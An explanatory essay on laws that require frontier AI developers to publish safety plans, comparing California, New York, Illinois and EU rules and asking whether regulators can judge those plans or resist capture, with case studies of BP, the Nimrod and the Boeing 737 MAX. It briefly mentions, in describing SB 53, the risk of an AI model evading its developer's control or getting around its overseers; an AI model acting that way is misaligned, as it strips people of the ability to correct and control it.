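# Regulatory capture in AI safety law, and who can judge the safety plans it requires

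## What must AI companies write, and what is regulatory capture?

In a frontier AI safety plan, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models explains how it will find out whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. Companies wrote the first plans voluntarily. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 a larger group of developers promised to write their own. California, New York and Illinois have since made plans compulsory for the largest developers, and the European Union has made them part of the main route for complying with the AI Act, its general law on AI. Safety plans are called "frontier AI frameworks" in the state laws, "safety and security protocols" in older bills, and "Safety and Security Frameworks" in the EU.

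The laws require AI companies to write safety plans but mostly let them decide what the plans contain, an approach scholars call management-based regulation. This is sensible when companies know far more about the hazard than officials do, as they do with AI. But much then depends on who reads the plan, whether they can tell a good one from a bad one, and whether they have any reason to speak up about a bad one. Regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules or their enforcement to its own benefit, is one way this can go wrong.

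### What a plan contains

Most plans are built around a conditional promise that if tests show a model can do something dangerous, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) includes a threshold called High for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could give a novice (someone with only basic training in a relevant field) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal committee reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

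OpenAI applied this commitment in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the system had reached the High threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution and added safeguards such as automatic monitors that look for dangerous biology in conversations. Almost every important word in the commitment ("meaningful", "sufficiently") requires judgement, and OpenAI makes those judgements itself.

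The state laws require companies to write this kind of document but don't specify what they must promise. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lists ten topics that a plan must cover. A company has to describe how it sets its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it reviews those safeguards before a release or heavy internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. It also has to describe how it secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), responds to safety incidents, governs itself internally, uses national and international standards, and updates the plan. Finally, the plan must cover the risks from models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

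The plan only has to cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois copied the definition and the ten topics almost word for word.

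### The four regimes compared

Many commentaries on New York's law describe a version that never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article, so the version that applies is the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, follows the same template and adds a yearly independent audit.

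The EU's AI Act instead puts broadly worded duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice spells out one way to meet them. Companies may choose another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but many have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The commitment to write a safety plan is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code.

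| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue floor |
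| **What they must write** | A plan describing how the company "approaches" ten topics | A plan describing "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten topics | A plan describing how the company "approaches" the same ten topics | A "state-of-the-art" plan with risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and forecasts of when models will pass the next one; also a report on each model |
| **Who receives it** | The public, with redactions; the state's emergency office gets summaries of risk from internal use, but not the plan | The public, with redactions; a state office gets the same kind of summaries, and the plan only if it makes a rule requiring that | The public, with redactions; the state's emergency agency gets the summaries and a redacted audit report | The EU's AI Office, unredacted, within five business days |
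| **Largest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breach of the AI Act |
| **Date of effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; plan and audit 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

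SB 53 contains no start date of its own, so California's default rule for new statutes supplied one.

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, so its rules cover more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ and around fifteen between the two thresholds. Developers seldom publish how much computing they used, so the true number above 10²⁶ is probably higher. The rules still apply to few companies, and the experts who drafted the EU chapter assumed that it would cover between 5 and 15.

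The penalties differ much more than the thresholds do. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the state laws begin to apply. For a company with $20 billion in revenue it is 0.005%, while the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. A state could in principle fine a company for several violations, which would narrow the gap a little. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has also been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, and require a company to correct its practices or reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

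I would not read too much into the size of the fines alone, 

because what officials get to see matters too. Under the state laws a developer may black out parts of the published plan to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, and keep the original for five years. By default, then, an official in Sacramento or Albany reads the same redacted plan as anyone else with a web browser, while an official at the AI Office reads the whole thing.

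### Following a plan and having a good one

All three states can fine a company that breaks its own plan, but none sets a minimum level of safety the plan must reach. This is the difference between a compliance check (did the developer do what its plan and the law require?) and an adequacy check (would the plan keep the risk acceptably low if the developer followed it?).

Someone checking OpenAI's compliance with its promise about biological weapons when it released ChatGPT agent would want to know whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether its committee reviewed the results, and whether the safeguards were working on the day of release. Records and dates would settle most of these questions, and a careful auditor who knows little biology could do a fair part of the work.

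Someone checking a plan's adequacy would have to ask harder questions. Can tests on harmless stand-in tasks reveal whether a model would help with a real pathogen? Would the monitors catch a user who spreads the work over many innocent-looking conversations? Is "meaningful help to a novice" the right threshold? Answering these questions takes people who know both biology and machine learning, and even they may disagree.

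A company can pass the first kind of check and fail the second. Suppose a developer's plan promised only to ask each new model whether it was dangerous, and to release it if the model answered no. The developer could keep that promise. New York officials might object that the plan does not describe the company's methods "in detail", but that objection is only to the description, and a company could describe a useless test at length.

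Of the four regimes, only the EU Code names both checks. At least once a year, and sooner if something has gone wrong, a signatory must assess the "adequacy" of its plan (whether the measures are appropriate for the risks of its models, now and over the next 12 months) and its own "adherence" to the plan. The company does both assessments itself. But the AI Office holds the unredacted plan and can order a company to reduce a risk, so EU officials at least have the legal means to act on their own adequacy check. The Illinois audit, by contrast, checks compliance.

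### What counts as capture

When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", as Capitol News Illinois reported. This is capture in the everyday sense, in which politicians are too close to business. The academic definition is narrower, and capture in that sense is harder to prove.

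The idea of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. In his account, politicians supply regulation and industries demand it. A firm can gain a great deal from a favourable rule, such as one that keeps out new competitors, so it organises to get one. The cost is spread over millions of consumers, who each lose too little to fight it. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be more generous where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to threaten their business.

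On Stigler's account, capture is close to the normal condition of regulation, which makes it rather too easy to find, since nearly every rule benefits some firm. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They say capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, either in the law itself or in how officials apply it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the benefits of a rule that is still worth having. An industry can also use its influence to weaken rules, rather than to obtain the protective rules Stigler had in mind. Carpenter calls this corrosive capture, and it is closer to what Pritzker was complaining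 about.

Under this definition, someone who alleges capture has to state what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. They also have to show that the policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry acted to cause the shift. A company's support for a law does not prove capture, because a law can benefit both the company and the public. Lobbying does not prove it either if the lobbying failed or improved the law.

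For AI safety plans, the first part of this burden is the difficult one. Lobbying leaves records, but to show that a weak plan requirement harmed the public, a critic alleging capture must first judge what an adequate plan would contain, and there is not much agreement about that.

### Captured writers, captured enforcers, and officials who cannot judge

Suppose a state's largest AI developers publish their safety plans every year, no official ever objects, and nobody pays a fine. The plans might be good. If they are not, there are at least three explanations for the lack of objections and fines, and people often confuse them.

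The industry may have captured the people who wrote the rule. For example, lobbyists might persuade legislators to delete a requirement that would have served the public. Every official could then enforce the remaining requirements honestly, and every company could obey them. Watching the enforcers would not reveal the capture, because the lobbying changed the rule itself. The evidence would be in earlier drafts and records of who asked for which changes.

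The industry may also capture the people who enforce a law, even if the law itself is sound. An attorney general's office might drop strong cases under pressure from a large local employer, or an inspector might go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. Detecting this kind of capture requires looking at which cases officials pursued and which they let go, because it doesn't appear in the text of the law.

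The remaining explanation is that the regulator has not been captured but has nobody who can judge the plans. SB 53 sends its incident reports and risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says the law "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI". The EU has had a related problem. In a statement that accompanied the Code's safety chapter in July 2025, the experts who had led its drafting praised the AI Office's technical recruits but warned that there were too few of them. They wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They wrote that the existing staff had so many urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow what was happening at the frontier of AI development.

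The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Limits on lobbying, or on officials taking jobs in the industry, do nothing for an office whose staff are honest but cannot understand a technical evaluation. If the staff are capable but their leaders do not want to find problems, more money and better salaries do little.

Incapacity and capture can overlap in two ways. An office without its own experts has to learn about the technology from the companies, and may come to see the risks as they do, even if no one intended it. The legal scholar James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture, but it fits awkwardly with their definition, which requires intent. An industry can also lobby to keep an agency short of money and staff. That meets the definition if someone can show that the lobbying happened, that it worked, and that it left the public worse off.

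## Why might a required safety plan mean nothing?

A safety plan can become a formality even if no company has captured its regulator. A vague plan is easier to write and follow than a specific one, and it lets the company decide the hard cases later. Only a skilled reader can tell a vague plan from a good one, and a reader who gains nothing by objecting will usually keep quiet. So companies learn that vague plans pass, and those that took more trouble see no reward for it. Over time, the plans come to have all the right headings but no binding commitments.

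### Cheap promises and quiet readers

Suppose one developer promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" before it releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It has promised almost nothing that it could clearly break. A rival promises to pay ten biologists to attack its safeguards for two weeks, and to postpone the release if any of them succeeds. A prosecutor can check this published promise, and to keep it the rival has to find the biologists and may have to hold back its product while competitors sell theirs.

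California's SB 53 leaves room for both plans. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. An earlier draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. The committee pointed out that the draft would not have required them to keep that ability. A developer that could not shut down its model could therefore have complied by saying so.

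The state laws also give companies a reason to promise less. A state can fine a company for breaking any specific promise in its safety plan, so a cautious company lawyer would strike out some of these promises.

A vague plan can still be honest, because nobody yet knows the right test for some of these dangers, and a precise promise that looks sensible in January may be pointless by December. Telling honest uncertainty from evasion takes knowledge of the subject. Anyone can see that a plan covers ten topics, or that it contains no number, date or named decision-maker, but a plan that looks thorough is harder to judge. Suppose a company sets its danger threshold at 50% on a virology test and its model scores 40%. A specialist would know, as most lawyers would not, to ask whether the testers gave the model search tools and several attempts, since either might raise the score above 50%.

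The weakest step in the argument is the claim that skilled readers with nothing to gain will stay silent. Some object out of conscience or professional pride, and academics and journalists can build careers on finding faults. A safer claim is that readers with nothing to gain object less often, and that a law should not rely on them to object.

### The fight over SB 1047

Supporters of AI regulation made much of this argument themselves while defending SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to write and follow a safety plan. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023, asked on Twitter for the chain of events by which the bill would make the world safer. The forum post *What is SB 1047 for?* (2024) was a reply to him.

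According to the post, the bill mostly turned the companies' voluntary promises into duties, and the real benefit would come later, when a model eventually failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Officials would then ask the company how it knew the model was safe. The company would produce a plan, probably a bad one, and a state board would explain to the attorney general why it was bad. An early version of the bill would have let the attorney general stop the model at that point, but by the time of the post this step needed further political work.

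The post acknowledged that the tests the bill needed were missing. Researchers could build tests that show a model is dangerous with a lot of labour, but tests that show a dangerous model is under control would need new breakthroughs. The bill also needed outside audits that were more than a "bureaucratic sham", and somebody to keep the industry from capturing whatever standard emerged.

A commenter under the post thought SB 1047's best feature was transparency, but said companies could defeat it by writing long, pleasant-sounding documents with little concrete in them. As evidence, the commenter said that even the best voluntary plans of the time, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, let company leaders decide whether safeguards were good enough. Racing against competitors gave every company a reason to keep that freedom. The commenter proposed making it "someone's job" in government to evaluate the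 plans, so that an official would read fifty pages of corporate prose and work out what was missing or misleading. Employees would also need a way to report misleading plans, but that would work only if officials could understand the reports.

Lawmakers had already cut the new state division that might have done this job. They kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which by then could only give advice. It had seats for experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, and its members could not hold a financial interest in the companies it regulated. Another commenter expected any long-lived bureaucracy to become corrupt by default, and suggested a board that mixed people who care about the outcome, people who know the technology, and people used to dealing with conflicts of interest, such as judges. SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, created no such board.

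The worry about finding capable officials is older than the bill. In August 2023, Thomas Larsen's *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* announced an advocacy group that wanted a federal authority to license advanced AI systems. In a forum thread about the group, one sympathetic commenter wrote that the authority would need a leader who really understood the subject, and that such people "would probably hate the job". The commenter thought this problem was fixable, but that someone would have to fix it.

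Three years on, proposals still tend to skip this step. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI policy blueprint because it reads as a list of obligations but is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The criticism covers requirements such as severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports.

### Putting numbers on it

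A simple model shows how skill, incentives and penalties fit together. It is only an illustration, and the figures are invented. Suppose a company can write either a real plan or an empty one, and that it cares only about money. It writes a real plan if

d × r × S ≥ c

where d is the chance that the evaluator detects an empty plan, r is the chance that an evaluator who has detected one reports it, S is what the company then loses (the sanction), and c is the extra cost of writing and following a real plan. The product of d and r is an old idea in accounting. Linda DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit in 1981 as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it.

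Suppose a real plan costs $20 million more than an empty one, and the evaluator has a 50% chance of detecting an empty plan (d) and a 50% chance of reporting one it detects (r). A company that writes an empty plan then has a one-in-four chance of being sanctioned, so the sanction must be at least $80 million to cancel out the expected savings. With the same odds, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would justify spending only an extra $250,000 on a real plan. Even if the evaluator detected and reported every empty plan, the company would save $19 million by writing one.

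For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $20 million seems a reasonable guess at the added cost of a real plan. It is about nine hours' revenue. A one-month delay to a release would cost that much by itself if it reduced that month's revenue by 1.2%. The true figure could easily be higher, or it could be close to zero for a company that would have done most of the work anyway.

The sanction is harder to estimate. A company caught with an empty plan may also lose customers and staff, or provoke a stricter law, and those losses could be much larger than the fine. But a company that faithfully follows a vague plan may never pay a state fine. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million. At that maximum, a real plan would cost less than the expected fine even if the chance that an empty plan is both detected and reported were only about 3%.

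SB 1047 would have fallen between the two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) explains that the bill's final form limited penalties to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the limits would be $100 million and $300 million. These penalties would have applied only after a violation had caused serious harm or an imminent threat of it.

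Because d and r multiply, raising the one that is already high does little. If an evaluator detects 90% of empty plans but reports only 5% of those, the sanction would have to be about $444 million. Training the evaluator to detect every empty plan lowers that only to $400 million, while getting them to report half of what they detect lowers it to $44 million. For an evaluator who is willing to report but does not know the subject, training helps more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That suggests d is low even for broken promises, which are easier to spot than vague ones.

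The formula also assumes that the evaluator never objects to a good plan. Suppose the evaluator objects to 25% of empty plans and 15% of real ones. Writing a real plan then lowers the company's chance of a sanction by only ten percentage points, so the sanction must reach $200 million. If the evaluator objects to both kinds equally often, the company gains nothing by writing a real plan, so no sanction is large enough. Heavy penalties therefore can't make up for a regulator that doesn't understand the plans.

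### When an evaluator speaks up

So far r has been a fixed number, but it depends on what the evaluator stands to lose. Take an auditor whom the developer pays. If the auditor reports a fault, it may lose the client. If it hides the fault, somebody may find out later. An auditor that cares only about money reports the fault if

q × L > F

where q is the chance that somebody exposes the concealment, L is what the auditor would then lose, and F is the value of the fees it gives up by reporting. Suppose the developer pays $2 million a year and the auditor expects to keep the contract for five years, so that F is $10 million. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, L has to exceed $100 million. A small specialist firm may not have $100 million to lose, however severe the penalty on paper. If exposure is as likely as not, L only has to exceed $20 million. A back-check, in which a second inspector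 independently examines a sample of the cases, works by raising q.

Officials collect no fees from developers, but many could later work for one, and a job offer can take the place of a fee. They often lose little by staying silent, because few people will ever know what they noticed.

Skill and incentive combine in four ways. The evaluators in the table are hypothetical.

| | **Has a reason to report faults** | **Has little or no reason to report faults** |
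|---|---|---|
| **Can tell a real plan from an empty one** | Objects to specific weaknesses, so the company has a reason to fix them. Example: an engineer at an insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe | Sees the weaknesses and lets them pass, and the approval reassures everyone else. Example: an expert auditor that depends on one developer's fees |
| **Cannot tell them apart** | Objects to what is easy to see, such as missing headings and late filings, so the company writes longer documents. Example: an ambitious prosecutor with no technical staff | Files the plan. Example: an emergency office with no AI specialists and many other duties |

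An expert auditor who signs a safety plan but stays silent about its flaws may do more harm than an office that only files it, because the expert's signature can persuade customers, legislators and the developer's own board that the model is safe. People are unlikely to take a filing stamp as evidence of safety.

### Older versions of the argument

Sociologists and accounting scholars described this pattern long before AI safety plans existed. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman drew on a survey of 346 organisations to study how American employers responded to civil rights law. She argued that the laws were unclear about what counted as compliance, dealt more with procedure than with results, and were weakly enforced. Employers responded by creating things that outsiders could see, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures.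 Edelman argued that these signalled compliance whether or not they changed who got hired, though she did not think they were always empty.

In her later book *Working Law* (2016), Edelman described how judges increasingly accepted a policy or a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without asking whether it worked. The employers' own idea of compliance thus became part of what the law meant. SB 53 could allow the same thing, because it requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their plans, and if every large developer writes a thin plan, thin plans become the consensus.

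Michael Power wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) to explain why audits had spread so quickly through British institutions. Auditors can't redo all the work they examine, so they often check the organisation's system for checking itself. For a safety plan, an auditor might confirm that a committee met and signed off the test results, without checking whether the tests were any good. Power thought audits could go wrong in two ways. The organisation may set up an office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may change the work itself, so that people spend their time on whatever an auditor can count. A developer would have the second problem if its best safety researchers spent their weeks preparing evidence for auditors, even though its paperwork would look excellent.

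Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) describes the closest parallel to AI. Clarke studied plans for disasters that organisations had little or no experience with, including recovery from nuclear war and the evacuation of Long Island after a reactor accident. He called many of them "fantasy documents". The planners didn't know enough to make a workable plan, so they borrowed from events that seemed similar. Civil defence planners, for example, treated a nuclear attack rather like a very large natural disaster. The plans were still useful for persuading the public, and often the planners too, that somebody was in control.

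The company in the model above knows that its plan is empty and has worked out that it benefits from this, whereas Edelman's managers and Clarke's planners could be quite sincere. A larger fine may change the behaviour of a company that is calculating. People who believe their plan works don't expect anyone to find fault with it, so a larger fine affects them much less, and they need somebody to show them where the plan fails.

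### The regulator worth capturing

Hiring experts may help if nobody can judge the plans, but economists have shown that it can also create a new problem. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) analyses a legislature, a regulatory agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, but the legislature does not. The agency sometimes finds evidence of the true costs, which it can pass on or hide but not forge.

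In a simplified example, a legislature pays a firm for a service that could cost either $80 million or $100 million. The legislature doesn't know which, so it pays $100 million to be sure of getting the service. If the true cost is $80 million, the firm keeps the extra $20 million for as long as the legislature doesn't find out. Suppose the agency then finds proof of the lower cost. The firm would give up almost $20 million to keep that proof hidden, so the legislature has to make reporting worth more to the agency than whatever the firm can offer. If the agency finds no proof, the firm has no reason to offer it anything.

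In this model, a regulator is worth capturing only if it is well informed. An industry also has more power when it wants the legislature to stay ignorant than when it wants the truth to come out, because a captured agency can help it only by hiding evidence. A developer with an empty safety plan is in the stronger position, since it wants the legislature not to find out.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) extends this kind of model over time. The firm and the policymaker deal with each other indefinitely, while the agency's experts, who can sometimes hide what they find, come and go. This seems to fit AI, where a specialist may leave government after two years but a developer will still be operating long afterwards.

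In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature protects itself partly by reducing what the firm can gain from regulation. It uses contracts that follow the firm's actual costs more closely, which leave the firm less extra money to protect. This approach is hard to apply to safety plans, because a company writes a real plan only if the sanction for an empty one is large, and a large sanction also makes the evaluator's silence more valuable. A developer facing an $80 million loss would gain by offering the evaluator any favour worth less than that. If the developer could pass the whole sum to the evaluator, and the chance of exposure were one in ten, the evaluator would have to face a loss of more than $800 million for honesty to be the better financial choice.

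Real figures would be much lower, because bribery is a crime and lawful favours such as consulting contracts are a clumsy way to buy silence. Even so, a legislature that raises the penalties for developers should also raise the chance of catching dishonest evaluators. An agency that knows nothing would avoid this problem only because it would be of no use to anyone.

### Why an unread plan might still matter

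The argument leaves out the effect that writing a plan can have on the company itself, even if no outsider ever reads it. The company has to decide who runs the tests, who sees the results and who can delay a release. An engineer worried about a launch can then point to a plan the chief executive approved. Evidence from other industries suggests that planning can change what firms do. If it also changes what AI developers do, the cost condition is too pessimistic.

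Research on AI companies gives this objection some support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Over the period studied, awareness of responsible AI grew, the work became more professional and routine, and more companies adopted guidelines and documentation. Deng and colleagues also think the mere expectation of regulation can lead companies to build capacity. But practitioners often still lacked training and support from their organisations. Deng and colleagues urge policymakers to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

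That is roughly what Edelman would have predicted, with the visible structures appearing before the substance. But the evidence is not strong enough to settle much. The review covers fairness, privacy and other topics as well as safety. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they can describe what practitioners experienced but can rarely show that a document caused a change.

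The other major objection is that a false public statement can expose a company to legal liability later. One reply to the SB 1047 post described a hypothetical lawsuit after an AI system had killed hundreds of people, in which the developer had told the government it had a shutdown procedure but had none. Even if nobody read the plan when it came out, it would then be the plaintiffs' best evidence. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

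This threat could be large enough to matter even without an evaluator. Suppose a $100 billion catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, and there is a 50% chance that a court would then make the developer pay for it because its plan was false. The developer's expected cost is $50 million, more than the $20 million a real plan costs in the earlier example. But a developer can't lose more than it owns, executives may give little thought to an unlikely lawsuit, and the lawsuit would come only after the deaths. Another commenter expected SB 1047 to help mainly after a limited disaster, and to make little difference if the first disaster was also the last.

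A more basic problem is that the threat of a later lawsuit applies to false statements, and a vague statement is hard to prove false. A developer that promised a shutdown procedure and never built one could be sued successfully, but probably not if it had promised only to "consider appropriate shutdown measures." On its own, the fear of a lawsuit may lead companies to replace specific lies with statements that are true but vague.

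A vague safety plan might not protect a developer from a negligence claim, because a court can ask what a careful company would have done, whatever the defendant promised. Plaintiffs could cite a competitor's plan as an example of reasonable care, but only if the competitor had published a specific plan and followed it.

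## Have required safety plans worked in other industries?

Oil companies, aircraft makers and chemical plants have had to produce safety documents for decades, with mixed results. Official inquiries have described in detail how an oil spill plan, a military safety case and the certification of an airliner failed. But there is some decent evidence that planning rules can make firms cleaner or safer, sometimes even when nobody outside the firm judges the plans.

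### BP's oil spill plan

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a leak that lasted 87 days. BP, which owned most of the well, had a spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, as American law required. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had approved the plan in 2009.

BP claimed in the plan that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, about eight times the 60,000 or so barrels a day that the well leaked. During the spill, skimming vessels collected only about 3% of the 4.9 million barrels that came out of the well. That total, roughly 150,000 barrels, was less than a third of what BP had claimed it could recover in a single day.

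Federal rules let companies estimate their oil recovery capacity from the rated pumping speed of their skimmers, reduced by a standard factor. An official could confirm that BP had done this calculation correctly without asking whether skimmers could find enough thick oil on the open sea to pump, so the estimate could comply with the rules and still be inadequate.

Other mistakes were much easier to spot. *Deep Water*, the final report of President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, lists several. BP named a wildlife expert who had died years before it submitted the plan. It also included walruses among the animals at risk, though none live in the Gulf, because it had copied material from government websites without checking that the material applied there. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had filed almost identical plans,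 three of which also mentioned walruses.

Noticing that walruses don't belong in a plan for the Gulf of Mexico takes no technical expertise, so either nobody at MMS read the plan closely or nobody who did had a reason to send it back. Judging the recovery claim would have taken expertise, which the agency also seems to have been short of. According to a commission staff report quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston trying to oversee BP's efforts to stop the leak, and one of them compared it to standing in a hurricane. BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except to drill a relief well, which takes months.

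So MMS lacked both the skill and the incentive to read the plans carefully. It also collected the government's royalties from offshore oil, which gave it a reason to keep the drilling going. It is harder to say whether the industry had captured the agency. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture*, a blog post, calls MMS a textbook example and mentions meals, gifts and rubber-stamped inspections. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff had taken gifts from oil companies, but the best-known cases involved platform inspectors in Louisiana and royalty staff in Colorado. Those cases don't show that anyone used gifts to get BP's spill plan approved. A busy office with nothing to gain from careful reading could have approved it without any favours.

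### The Nimrod safety case

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system set out their reasons and evidence for thinking it safe enough for the job it will do. British regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft, including the RAF's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that had been flying for about 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team completed the third in 2005, as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* explains. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

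On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot part of the aircraft, in a compartment that had no fire protection and that the crew could not get to.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His report, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He called the actual safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open, but its managers let the MOD believe the work was complete. The MOD team had given the project to a fairly junior member of staff. QinetiQ endorsed the result without reading BAE's reports properly.

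It would be hard to blame this on a shortage of available expertise. BAE knew the aircraft, and QinetiQ had grown out of the MOD's own research laboratories. The people involved had little reason to use that expertise, because most of them assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Like the planners behind Lee Clarke's "fantasy documents", they seem mostly to have been sincere. QinetiQ had a further problem, since an objection would have made trouble for the MOD team it was advising. (Experiments on who pays the inspector, discussed in the next section, test how much this kind of relationship matters.)

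Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were worth having, but he wanted them shorter, easier to understand and written closer to the people who used the equipment. In a statement on his *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, which included a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness.

### Boeing's authorised representatives

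The Boeing 737 MAX is a looser comparison, because Boeing had to show that the aircraft met detailed technical standards rather than simply write its own plan. It is relevant because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives", but they were supposed to act for the FAA.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

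*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the findings of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA, and the FAA's rules did not require them to.

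The committee's staff also obtained a survey Boeing ran of its representatives in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. In the earlier model's terms, these evaluators had a high chance of detecting a fault (d) and a lower chance of reporting it (r).

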